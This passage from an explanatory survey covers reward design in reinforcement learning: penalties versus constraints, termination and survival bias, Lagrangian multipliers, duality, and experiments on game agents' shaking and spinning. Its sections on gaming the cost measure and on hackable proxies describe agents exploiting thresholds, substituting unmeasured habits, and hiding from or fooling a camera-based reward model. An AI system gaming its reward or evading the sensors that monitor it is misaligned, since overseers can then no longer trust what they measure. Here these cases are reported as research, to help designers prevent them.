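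A bonus on every step has the opposite effect. If the designer replaces the per-step penalty with a bonus of 0.1, the smooth route is worth 14.1, standing still until time runs out is worth 20, and waiting beside the goal to arrive on the last step is worth 29.1. Without discounting, any bonus makes it best to arrive as late as possible. With a discount factor of 0.99, postponing a reward of 9.5 by one step reduces its value by 0.095, so a bonus smaller than that does no harm.

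A designer can create such a bonus by accident. Rewarding each calm step with 0.1 is equivalent to penalising each twitch by 0.1 and adding 0.1 to every step. The smooth route has 46 calm steps and is again worth 14.1, while standing still is worth 20. When all episodes have the same length, the added reward is the same for every policy and doesn't change which one is best. When the agent can influence the length, the designer has to consider how episodes end before choosing between a bonus and a penalty, as Roy and colleagues advise.

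*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traces both problems to the usual convention of giving the agent zero reward after an episode ends. This encourages the agent to end the episode early if every further step is penalised, and to prolong it if every further step is rewarded. The paper studies agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations, with a second network rewarding each step according to how closely it resembles the expert's. In its example, the expert takes one step to a middle state and another to the goal. The agent receives about 0.3 for the first of these steps, 0.48 for the last and nothing for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal gives a total discounted reward of 0.77, while going back once and repeating the first step gives 1.06. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward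 functions* (2020) calls the incentive to prolong the episode "survival bias" and the incentive to end it "termination bias".

Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. A designer who writes the reward by hand can do something similar by penalising a crash for all the steps it avoids. For the robot, this means a penalty of 39.6 points for the 198 remaining steps. The total penalty for crashing is then 40, the same as for standing still, and the smooth route is best again. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found that early termination created a local optimum when balancing a pendulum under accumulating penalties. It suggests either a termination penalty like this one or a bonus for staying in the episode.

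The bonus has to be the right size. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results when they tested the policies with the bonus removed. With no bonus, the walker fell forward and did not learn to walk, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without stepping forward. *HuMBLE* (2026) still adds a constant survival reward to discourage ending the episode and to keep the total reward positive.

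*Synaptic motor adaptation* (2023) instead clips negative total rewards to 0 at each step, to keep its robot from finding "self-terminating solutions". But this can make some penalties ineffective. If a step earns 0.2 for the task and loses 0.5 for a twitch, the robot receives 0 instead of −0.3. A second penalty on the same step would leave the reward at 0, so the robot has no reason to avoid it.

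### Gaming the cost measure

Now suppose the robot's counter registers only steering reversals instead of every twitch, and the robot finds a fourth option, which is to hold the wheel steady but surge and brake 20 times for a task reward of 9.9. With no penalty, the jittery route is still better. At any weight above 0.005, surging is the best policy, so the penalty replaces one unwanted habit with another. Raising the weight makes the problem worse, because surging's lead over the smooth route grows from 0.8 at a weight of 0.1 to 4.4 at a weight of 1.

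A similar substitution occurs if the counter has a threshold. If it ignores steering changes below 10 degrees, the robot can repeatedly swing the wheel by 9 degrees without penalty. If the threshold is lowered to 5 degrees, the robot can swing the wheel by 4 instead. A penalty that grows smoothly with the size of the change has no threshold to stay under, but it also penalises turns the robot needs, which lowers the highest usable weight.

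The agent may also hide the behaviour from the sensor. If a ceiling camera counts the twitches, a robot that travels behind the furniture receives little penalty however much it twitches there. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the learned reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. They treat sensor tampering as a special case of reward hacking. A reward function could in principle forbid it, but only if the state on which the reward depends records the effects of the tampering.

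*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* cites a classification by Pan and colleagues (2022) that separates such errors from badly chosen weights. In an ontological error, the reward measures a stand-in for what matters, such as counting reversals to measure twitching. In a scope error, it measures the right thing over too small a domain, such as only the part of the room the camera can see. Changing the weight fixes neither error, and replacing the counter with a learned judge may not help either, because the agent can learn to game the judge, as Li and Shi warn.

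### When a partial penalty is hackable

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to train on an imperfect reward, which they call a proxy. With $J_1(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its return under the proxy, the earlier test for *hackable* rewards is that some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

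If no such pair exists, improving the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

Their main theorem shows that such safety is almost impossible over a large set of policies. If the two rewards are not hackable and neither is constant across the set, they must rank all the policies in the same order. The result holds for finitely many states and actions and a policy set that contains an open set, meaning that it includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all randomised policies qualifies, as do the set of all policies with returns close to the best and the set of all nearly deterministic policies, so ruling out bad or very random policies does not avoid the result.

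The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and a small enough shift stays within an open set of policies.

An imperfect reward can be safe when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is not hackable if each policy fixes which rooms the robot cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If randomised policies are allowed, the attic-and-bedroom proxy becomes hackable too. It scores cleaning the attic half the time above always cleaning the kitchen, although the owner prefers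 the second.

By the theorem, if a designer penalises only part of an unwanted behaviour, the written reward is hackable unless the missing part makes no difference to the ranking. Suppose the designer of the surging robot dislikes surges as much as reversals and would deduct 0.1 for each. The true reward is then 7.9 for surging and 9.1 for the smooth route, but the written reward ranks surging higher. Skalse and colleagues also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that leaving out features can make the true reward arbitrarily low, assuming diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a later proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must put too little effort into the qualities those measures omit.

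Even a penalty that counts everything is hackable if its weight is slightly off. Suppose the right penalty for each twitch is 0.2, but the designer writes 0.1. The written reward gives 8 to a robot that takes the jittery route and 7.28 to one that takes the smooth route on 80% of runs and stands still on the rest. With the right penalty, they would score 6 and 6.96, so the order reverses. Taking the smooth route on every run is still the best of these options under both weights, and a robot that learns to do this does what the designer wants.

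The theorem therefore doesn't predict that a trained agent will misbehave. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They consider every pair of policies because training often stops before reaching the best one, and a step that improves the proxy may then make the true result worse. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

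Later work seeks weaker guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, the best one under the written reward and a trusted reference policy, and gives conditions under which the rewards are not hackable on that pair. A penalty with a slightly wrong weight could pass this test. The reversal counter would fail it if the reference were the smooth route, because surging scores higher under the written reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains against a set of plausible rewards that correlate with the true one, so that the policy does not depend on the flaws of a single measure.

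*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects Skalse and colleagues' theorem that every finite list of policies has some safe, imperfect proxy. The theorem fails when the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line. The paper also derives the main theorem from a more general theory that covers simulator errors. Over large policy sets, almost any inaccurate simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and a finite list does not guarantee that a safe, inaccurate simulator exists. So a penalty with the right measure and weight can still favour the wrong policy if the simulator is inaccurate about how much twitching helps the robot.

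## Theory: constraints and when they differ from penalties

The robot in the previous section twitched 20 times, 4 times or not at all, depending on the penalty weight. A designer who knows that 4 twitches are acceptable can set a limit of 4 and have the training algorithm choose the weight.

The standard model for such problems is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds one or more side costs, each with its own limit, to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning. With one side cost, the agent maximises its expected return $J_r(\pi)$ while keeping its expected side cost $J_c(\pi)$ at or below $d$, which is the average constraint introduced earlier.

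Without a constraint, there is always a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Roy and colleagues note that this is not always true with a constraint, and the best policy may have to choose between actions at random. Most of the differences between constraints and penalties follow from this.

### Turning a limit into an adjustable penalty

Most algorithms work with a combined score called the Lagrangian:

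$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the multiplier $\lambda$ to make this score as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower the score indefinitely by raising $\lambda$. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the task reward. The policy with the best score against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

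Algorithms reverse the order. They fix $\lambda$ first and look for the best policy given that value. Since $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, which is the penalty from the previous section. The algorithm then adjusts the multiplier according to how far the policy is from the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

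where $\eta$ is a small step size.

Suppose the limit is 4 twitches, $\eta$ is 0.001 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. The robot first learns the jittery route, which earns 10 points with 20 twitches. That is 16 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.016. The jittery route now scores 9.68 and the smooth one 9.44, so the robot stays jittery and $\lambda$ rises to 0.032. The jittery route then scores 9.36 and the smooth one 9.37, so the robot switches to the smooth route. That route has exactly 4 twitches, so $\lambda$ stops changing. Real systems rarely train the policy to completion in each round. They alternate small changes to the policy with even smaller changes to $\lambda$.

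### Why the two problems have the same value

For any multiplier, the highest possible Lagrangian score is at least as high as the reward of the best policy within the limit. The lowest of these upper bounds, over all multipliers, may still exceed that reward, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if the rewards and costs are bounded, some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the agent can use any randomised policy.

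The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Reward and side cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies, and therefore reward and side cost, lie halfway between theirs. This means that the curve of the best achievable reward against the limit on side cost never bends upwards, so the duality gap is zero.

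The slope of the curve is the *shadow price*, the reward the agent gives up when the limit is tightened by one unit. It also equals the multiplier that solves the problem. For the robot, the curve climbs by about 2.4 points per twitch up to a limit of 4 and by only 0.03 per twitch from there to 20. The curve has a corner at 4, and any weight between 0.03 and 2.4 gives the smooth route. The previous section found the same usable range for a fixed penalty.

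Neural networks can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error, but the bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. They tested this on a grid where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability and take a longer route. With exact optimisation, the gap effectively vanished. The gap grew when they made the policy treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy. They also concede that most networks in use output only an average action and sometimes its spread. Such a network can't choose evenly between hard left and hard right without often steering somewhere in between.

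The result can also fail when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves and wants a policy that is good in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which uncertainty about one probability creates a gap that disappears when the probability is known.

### A limit that no fixed weight reproduces

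When the duality gap is zero, the best multiplier gives the optimal value of the constrained problem, but training with that multiplier may not produce a policy that solves the problem.

Suppose an agent can follow policy A, which earns a reward of 10 with a side cost of 10, or policy B, which earns 4 with no side cost. The average cost must not exceed 5. The best solution is to use each policy half the time, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 5. With a fixed penalty weight $w$, A is worth $10 - 10w$ and B is worth 4, so the agent always uses A when $w$ is below 0.6 and always uses B when $w$ is above 0.6. A alone breaks the limit, and B alone meets it but earns 3 less than the mixture.

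When the multiplier is exactly 0.6, the Lagrangian score of A is $10 - 0.6 \times 5 = 7$, and that of B is $4 + 0.6 \times 5 = 7$. This equals the best reward achievable within the limit. But every mixture of A and B also scores 7, including those that break the limit, so maximising the score does not favour the equal mixture.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less abstract example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the middle, between them. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. A designer could instead give the agent 1 point per step in the middle and a fixed amount per step in each region. If both amounts are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little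 for the regions. If one region earns the agent more than 1 and more than the other region does, the agent moves there and never leaves. If both amounts are exactly 1, all policies are equally good.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect that several policies will commonly tie for best at the correct multiplier. For any fixed penalty weight, at least one best policy is deterministic, but meeting a limit often requires a randomised policy. When it does, the randomised policy must tie with a deterministic one at the correct multiplier.

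### Penalising only the excess

A penalty can reproduce the limit if it applies only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds it:

$$J_r(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

| Penalty | Weight | Always A | Always B | Equal mixture | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all cost | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | A |
| On all cost | 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | B |
| On the excess | 0.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 7 | A |
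| On the excess | 0.7 | 6.5 | 4 | 7 | Mixture |
| On the excess | 5 | −15 | 4 | 7 | Mixture |

Above 0.6, the weight on the excess no longer matters. Optimisation theorists call a penalty with this property exact. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions whenever $\kappa$ is greater than the constrained problem's multiplier $\lambda^*$. The proof assumes that the objective is concave, the constraint is convex and at least one candidate solution satisfies the constraint strictly. A constrained decision process meets the first two conditions when written in terms of action frequencies, but not when written in terms of a neural network's parameters.

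If a policy exceeds the limit, a penalty of $\kappa$ per unit lowers its score more than $\lambda^*$ per unit would, so its penalised score is below its Lagrangian score. No policy's Lagrangian score at $\lambda^*$ is higher than the reward of the best policy within the limit, and that policy incurs no penalty. Any policy that exceeds the limit therefore has a lower penalised score than the best policy within it.

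*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also states the theorem for weights equal to the multiplier, but the weight has to be strictly greater, because in the example, always using A at a weight of 0.6 scores 7, the same as the equal mixture.

The formula penalises the excess in the average cost. If the designer instead penalises the excess in each episode separately, and the agent picks A or B at the start of each one, every episode with A is 5 over the limit. The equal mixture then scores $7 - 2.5\kappa$, so the agent always uses B when the weight is above 1.2. An excess in the average can't be attributed to any single step or episode, so algorithms that penalise it estimate the average from a batch of experience and include the excess in the objective for updating the policy.

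The penalty must also grow in proportion to the excess. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) instead squares the excess, which makes the objective smoother and easier to analyse. In the example, a squared penalty leaves an excess of $0.3/\kappa$, which shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero, because the squared penalty for a tiny violation is almost zero.

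To use an exact penalty, the designer still has to know roughly how large the shadow price is. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found an upper bound intractable to estimate and used a constant weight of 5, which worked well across its tasks. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, warn that penalty methods need careful tuning and otherwise produce either overcautious policies or persistent violations, although setting the weight very high looks safe in theory. The shadow price also differs between environments, as Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured in heating control.

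### Oscillation

An adjustable multiplier also has trouble with the two-policy example. With a step size of 0.02 and a multiplier of 0.55, the agent chooses A and exceeds the limit by 5, so the multiplier rises to 0.65. The agent then switches to B and is 5 under the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 0.55 and the cycle repeats forever. The average reward of 7 and average cost of 5 over all rounds are exactly right, but a designer who stops training and deploys the current policy gets either A or B.

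The twitching robot settled down only because its limit happened to match one of its routes. With a limit of 5 instead of 4, it would take the jittery route in one round in 16.

In practice, the policy also takes time to respond. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' simulations, the multiplier passed the critical value after about 382,000 training runs, but the policy switched only after about 390,000, and the multiplier kept rising in the meantime. Belouadah and colleagues describe the same lag, in which the agent violates the limit while the multiplier is too small and becomes too cautious once it has grown too large. They add a correction that acts only while the agent exceeds the limit and is weaker where a small change to the policy has a large effect on the side cost.

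Many convergence proofs avoid the oscillation by applying to a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the designer would have to store every policy and draw one at random for each use, and that any single policy might violate the limit badly. Averaging the networks' parameters cannot replace the mixture, because the averaged network need not behave like the average of the policies.

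Lu and colleagues' own remedy includes a small bonus for randomness. In the example, with a bonus of strength $\tau$, the best policy for a given multiplier uses A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6 - 10\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

This falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the multiplier rises and equals one half at 0.6. The sudden jump between A and B therefore disappears, and the multiplier can settle if the steps are small enough. They tested their method on a problem with two actions, where the best policy takes one 30% of the time and the other 70%. The standard method kept oscillating, while theirs converged. The bonus slightly distorts the solution in most problems, so it has to be small.

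Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the oscillation by adding the multiplier to the state, so that the agent learns what to do for every value the multiplier might take. After training, the multiplier continues to change with the measured cost. It records how far the agent has gone over or under its limits, and the agent switches between policies accordingly. They prove that the long-run average then meets every limit with probability one, and that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a test with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

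This method needs reliable measurements of the side cost after deployment, which a designer who trained the agent in simulation may no longer have. It also guarantees a limit only on the long-run average of that cost, so it can't enforce a hard constraint.

### How agents exploit limits and how limits fail

An agent gains nothing by staying below its limit, so it will use the whole allowance if that earns even a little more reward. Suppose the designer of the twitching robot sets a generous limit of 10. The best policy then takes the jittery route on three runs out of eight, which raises the average reward from 9.5 to 9.69. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 per twitch instead, the best policy would take the smooth route every time. The designer can also combine the limit with a small penalty, which discourages twitches even below the limit.

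An average limit also allows the agent to concentrate its violations in a few episodes. An accident with a cost of 1,000 is within a limit of 5 if it happens in one episode out of 200. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the best policy under such a limit may combine rare catastrophes with overcautious behaviour the rest of the time. When they trained a simulated car with an average limit, its mean cost was slightly below the limit, but many episodes exceeded it, and some had more than twice the permitted cost. A version that penalised only the excess within each episode reduced the expected excess to almost zero, with a fairly small loss of return.

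The way the designer adds up the cost can also create loopholes. If the limit applies to the discounted cost and the discount factor is 0.99, a twitch at step 200 counts only 0.13 times as much as one at the start, so the agent can meet the limit by delaying its twitches. Roy and colleagues avoid this by giving every step equal weight and limiting the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs. But an agent can lower that share by adding harmless steps. The jittery route has 20 twitches in 50 steps, or 40%. If the limit is 10% and there is no penalty for taking longer, the robot can meet the limit by standing still for 150 steps before taking that route.

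Sometimes no policy can meet all the limits. The smooth route requires 4 twitches, so a robot that must arrive on 90% of its runs will average at least 3.6. If the designer also demands an average of at most 2, at least one limit is always broken and the multipliers can grow without bound. The task reward then hardly affects training. A limit that the agent can meet, but only after long training, causes a similar problem temporarily. Roy and colleagues report that the multiplier can grow large enough to destabilise learning. They rescale the multipliers and the task weight so that the total is always one. This leaves the task with very little weight until the agent learns to meet its limits, so they also make task success a constraint.

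Finally, a constraint replaces the penalty weight with a limit but still relies on the same measure of the side cost. The robot that surged and braked instead of reversing its steering earned 9.9 with no counted reversals. Its policy satisfies any limit on reversals and is the best policy when the limit is zero.

### Enforcing a hard constraint

If the limit of 5 in the two-policy example is a hard constraint on every episode, it rules out A, and the agent earns 4 instead of 7. Adjusting a multiplier can't reliably enforce this limit, because the multiplier responds to averages and only after violations have occurred. Designers therefore usually intervene in the agent's actions or in the episode.

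The most direct method is to block forbidden actions before the agent chooses. This works well when the rule concerns the action itself. A program needs only the robot's previous command to stop it from reversing its steering, but to prevent collisions the program must predict where each action leads. It must often predict several steps ahead, because a robot that is already moving too fast may have no safe action left.

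Projection lets the agent propose any action and replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted one. Chen and colleagues use it to keep the rooms of a building within a comfortable temperature range. Because the agent controls airflow and heating rather than temperature itself, they need a model that predicts the next temperature from each action. They use this model to calculate the permitted actions for each zone at every step. A planning version of their controller also has a rule for choosing an action when none meets all the limits, which is to minimise the violation first and the energy cost second.

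Projection can also hide information from the learning algorithm. If ten proposed actions all lead to the same permitted action, they earn the same reward, and the agent gets no signal that some were much further from being acceptable.

The designer can also end the episode when the agent breaks the limit, as robot designers do for operating limits. This requires no model, only a way to detect the violation, but it acts after the violation and so can't prevent the first one. Termination deters the agent only by taking away the reward it would still have earned. A robot with 9.5 points still to earn therefore has a strong reason to avoid termination, while one that has already collected its reward has none. A robot that faces further penalties gains by ending the episode, as with the crash into the wall in the previous section.

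When an episode's total cost is limited, the agent also has to track how much of the allowance it has used. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that adds the remaining allowance to the state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the allowance runs out. In theory, any policy that could exceed the allowance with nonzero probability then has an expected return of minus infinity, so the agent must stay within the allowance with probability one.

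### Can one reward express every goal?

The two-policy example bears on an older dispute in reinforcement learning over Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the idea that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Constraints are only a convenience if the hypothesis is true, but if it is false, some goals need constraints or something else.

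*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on what happens in the current step. For example, suppose a robot passes through two corridors and may keep left in both or right in both, but must not switch sides. If a reward makes both permitted policies optimal, then left and right are both optimal in each corridor, so the forbidden policy of switching sides is optimal too.

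Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), showed when the hypothesis holds. The preferences behind the goal must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth condition on how preferences between futures change when the same step comes before them. One of the four axioms, independence, requires that someone who prefers B to A must prefer B for certain to a coin toss between A and B.

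A limit on the average cost violates this axiom. The designer prefers B to A because A exceeds the limit of 5, but prefers an equal mixture of the two to B because the mixture keeps to the limit and earns 7 instead of B's 4. No single reward for A and B can produce this ranking, since the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its parts.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the states leave out relevant history. If the robot in the corridors remembers which side it took first, a simple penalty for switching expresses the rule. A designer who limits average wear probably cares about the total wear on a machine over many episodes, and a reward can depend on that total. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say that no fixed combination of rewards can solve their monitoring task, but they train the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning after adding the multiplier to the state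 as a record of past costs. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much history the designer can put into the state.

Roy and colleagues consider the hypothesis a poor guide to design even if it is true, because the reward that expresses a goal may be too complicated for a person to write. For a designer who wants an agent to twitch less, this difficulty seems more important than whether the hypothesis is true. A suitable reward may well exist, but the limit "at most 4 twitches" is easier to write down and check.

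## Experiments in games: shaking, spinning and rules for characters

Video game characters interact with human players, so an agent's habit can still spoil the game even if it doesn't lower its score. Games also let researchers count unwanted movements exactly and train agents for millions of steps without wearing out motors. Two studies from 2022 and 2023 tested penalties and limits in games in detail, and work from 2025 and 2026 has extended them or tried other methods.

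### Measuring shaking and spinning

Ho and colleagues studied agents in 3D games that scored well but shook and spun in ways that people found unsettling. To measure shaking, they classified the sideways movement in each action as left, right or neither. A shake is a left followed by a right, or the reverse, with only "neither" actions in between. The shaking cost at each step is the number of shakes in the last eight actions divided by seven, the maximum possible. An agent that alternates between left and right at every step has a cost of 1, and one that changes direction three times in eight actions has a cost of 3/7. Turning left, waiting for seven actions and then turning right has a cost of zero, so agents are not discouraged from looking around slowly.

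The spinning cost is 1 whenever the agent completes a 360-degree turn. The total side cost is the sum of the shaking and spinning costs.

Adding the two measures penalizes shaking much more than spinning. A quick change of direction stays in the window for seven steps and adds 1/7 to the penalty at each, for a total of 1. In the paper's illustration, a full circle takes five turns and also adds a total of 1. An agent that shakes constantly would then receive five times the penalty per step of one that spins constantly.

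### Reducing the habit while protecting the score

The usual constrained problem maximises task reward under a limit on the side cost. Ho and colleagues considered this unsuitable because a designer can't know in advance how much shaking a game requires, and a limit set too low could stall training. They therefore reversed the problem:

$$\text{minimise } J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r(\pi) \ge V_{\text{th}}.$$

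The suggested threshold $V_{\text{th}}$ is 80% of the best return that an agent achieves without any penalty. The designer has to train such an agent first, but then only has to decide how much performance to give up.

The reversed problem, taken literally, has a weakness of its own. The jittery route from the earlier example earns 10 points, so the threshold would be 8. The smooth route earns 9.5 points with 4 twitches, but the agent can twitch even less by standing still on 16% of its runs, which brings its averages down to 8 points and 3.4 twitches. The agent gives up all the reward it is allowed to lose, like an agent that uses up its whole allowance of side cost.

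To solve the problem, Ho and colleagues turn it back into a penalty. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ now applies to the task reward, and dividing the objective by its weight gives a penalty weight of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda + \mu\,(V_{\text{th}} - J_r)},$$

where $\mu$ is a constant. While the agent performs badly, the denominator is large and the penalty is small. As performance rises, so does the penalty. This avoids the inaction trap early in training, but the weight can become infinite once the agent performs well enough. A second version of the method replaces the formula with a smooth curve that has a maximum:

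$$\frac{W}{1 + e^{-(V_{\text{avg}} - V_{\text{th}})/h}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{avg}}$ is the average return over the last ten episodes, $W$ is the maximum weight and $h$ controls how gradually the weight rises. With a threshold of 8 and both $W$ and $h$ equal to 1, the weight is 0.02 when the agent averages 4 points, 0.5 at 8 and 0.88 at 10. The designer still has to choose $W$, but a bad choice does less harm than with a fixed penalty, because the weight falls if performance drops.

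### Results in Banana Collector

In Banana Collector, an agent gains a point for each yellow banana it touches and loses one for each blue banana. Ho and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, three times each for a million steps, and recorded 80 games by 8 human players.

| Player | Task reward | Shaking | Spinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Highest | High | High |
| Fixed weight of 1 | Lowest of the agents | Almost none | Similar to no penalty by the end |
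| Growing weight, smooth curve | Slightly below the highest | Much reduced | Almost none |
| Growing weight, formula | Slightly below the highest | Similar to humans | Almost none |
| Humans | Below all the agents | Low | Almost none |

At a fixed weight of 1, the penalty for one quick change of direction equals the reward for a yellow banana, so the poor score is not surprising. Ho and colleagues attribute the remaining spinning to the large shaking penalty, which dominated the objective, so the agent learned to avoid shaking rather than spinning. This agent shook the least of the four and would have seemed the best if only shaking had been measured.

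The comparison with people covers only these two habits, and nobody judged whether the agents looked human. According to the paper's introduction, the agents shook less than people and spun slightly more, but according to its results section, the agent trained with the formula was close to the human level on both.

### When the habit helps the search

Ho and colleagues also trained agents on four games from DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D environments, for about 100 million frames per run. In a game about collecting good objects and a puzzle with keys and coloured doors, the growing weight almost eliminated shaking and spinning, and agents scored about the same as those trained without a penalty. In laser tag against three opponents, both the growing and fixed weights almost eliminated the habits. The agent without a penalty shook and spun a lot early on but had nearly stopped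 by the end of training, so the penalties made little difference to final behaviour.

The water maze was the exception. The agent must find a hidden platform, is then moved elsewhere, and has to find its way back. Shaking and spinning help it search. With the growing weight, the agent almost stopped doing either, and it scored higher than the agent with a fixed weight but lower than the one without a penalty. Its score also fluctuated, because the weight grew when the agent did well and discouraged the movements it needed to find the platform. Its score then fell, which reduced the weight and let it search freely again.

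In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025), a co-author of the 2023 study, tested penalties on 14 DeepMind Lab games, including the water maze. The tests compared no penalty, a penalty on shaking and spinning, and a penalty on loops. For the loop penalty, a program sorts what the agent sees into a limited number of states and penalises a return to any state visited in the last eight steps, unless the agent has stayed where it was. This penalty needs no information about the controls. The table gives the average behaviour cost and score over three runs for four of the games.

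| Game | Cost: no penalty | Cost: shaking and spinning penalty | Cost: loop penalty | Score: no penalty | Score: shaking and spinning penalty | Score: loop penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 201.3 | 13.4 | 60.5 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| Keys and doors | 65.6 | 1.1 | 17.0 | 23.9 | 19.5 | 30.0 |
| Finding goals | 170.3 | 1.5 | 71.5 | 93.6 | 39.1 | 60.0 |
| Sky maze | 109.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

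The penalty on shaking and spinning reduced the behaviour cost by at least 84% in all 14 games, but the score fell in nine games and rose in five. In one game the score rose from 2.2 to 4.6, while in the sky maze it fell almost to zero. With the loop penalty, the agent in the sky maze showed almost no unwanted behaviour and scored nothing. The inaction trap would produce this result, but these two numbers alone can't confirm it.

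In Lin's water maze experiment, the score did not fall when the habits became less frequent, which conflicts with the earlier result. The two experiments used different learning algorithms, and Lin's runs were much shorter, at 10 million game steps. A penalty on searching may do less harm to an agent that has not yet learned to search well. With three runs per condition, the small increase in score could also be chance. Either way, a designer can't predict from the game alone how suppressing a habit will affect the score, and has to measure it for the agent in question.

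### Learning from people instead of penalising habits

Lin argues that a penalty is a good way to encourage human-like behaviour because people play in too many ways to provide a single model, while it is easy to name things that no person does, such as spinning aimlessly. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the 2023 study, object in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* that someone must design each such penalty by hand.

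Their alternative restricts what the agent can do. A neural network compresses recordings of people into a limited set of short movements, each nine steps long in the main experiments. The agent learns which movement to choose, and the network adapts that movement to the current situation. No one has to define shaking, because movements that people never make are unlikely to be in the set.

Guo and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, twirls a pen and moves a ball, with 25 human demonstrations per task. Nineteen people watched pairs of videos and tried to pick the human. They mistook the best restricted agent for the human 39% of the time, compared with 24% for the same algorithm without the restriction. Guessing would have produced 50%, so they could still often tell the difference. The unrestricted agent opened the door in 96% of attempts,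 but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand, which one judge described as "glitching".

Whether the gain reduced success depended on the algorithm, although the paper says that it did not do so significantly. For the strongest algorithm, average success fell from 68% to 52%, and success at hammering fell from 100% to 56%. For two weaker algorithms, average success rose from 14% to 39% and from 19% to 28%.

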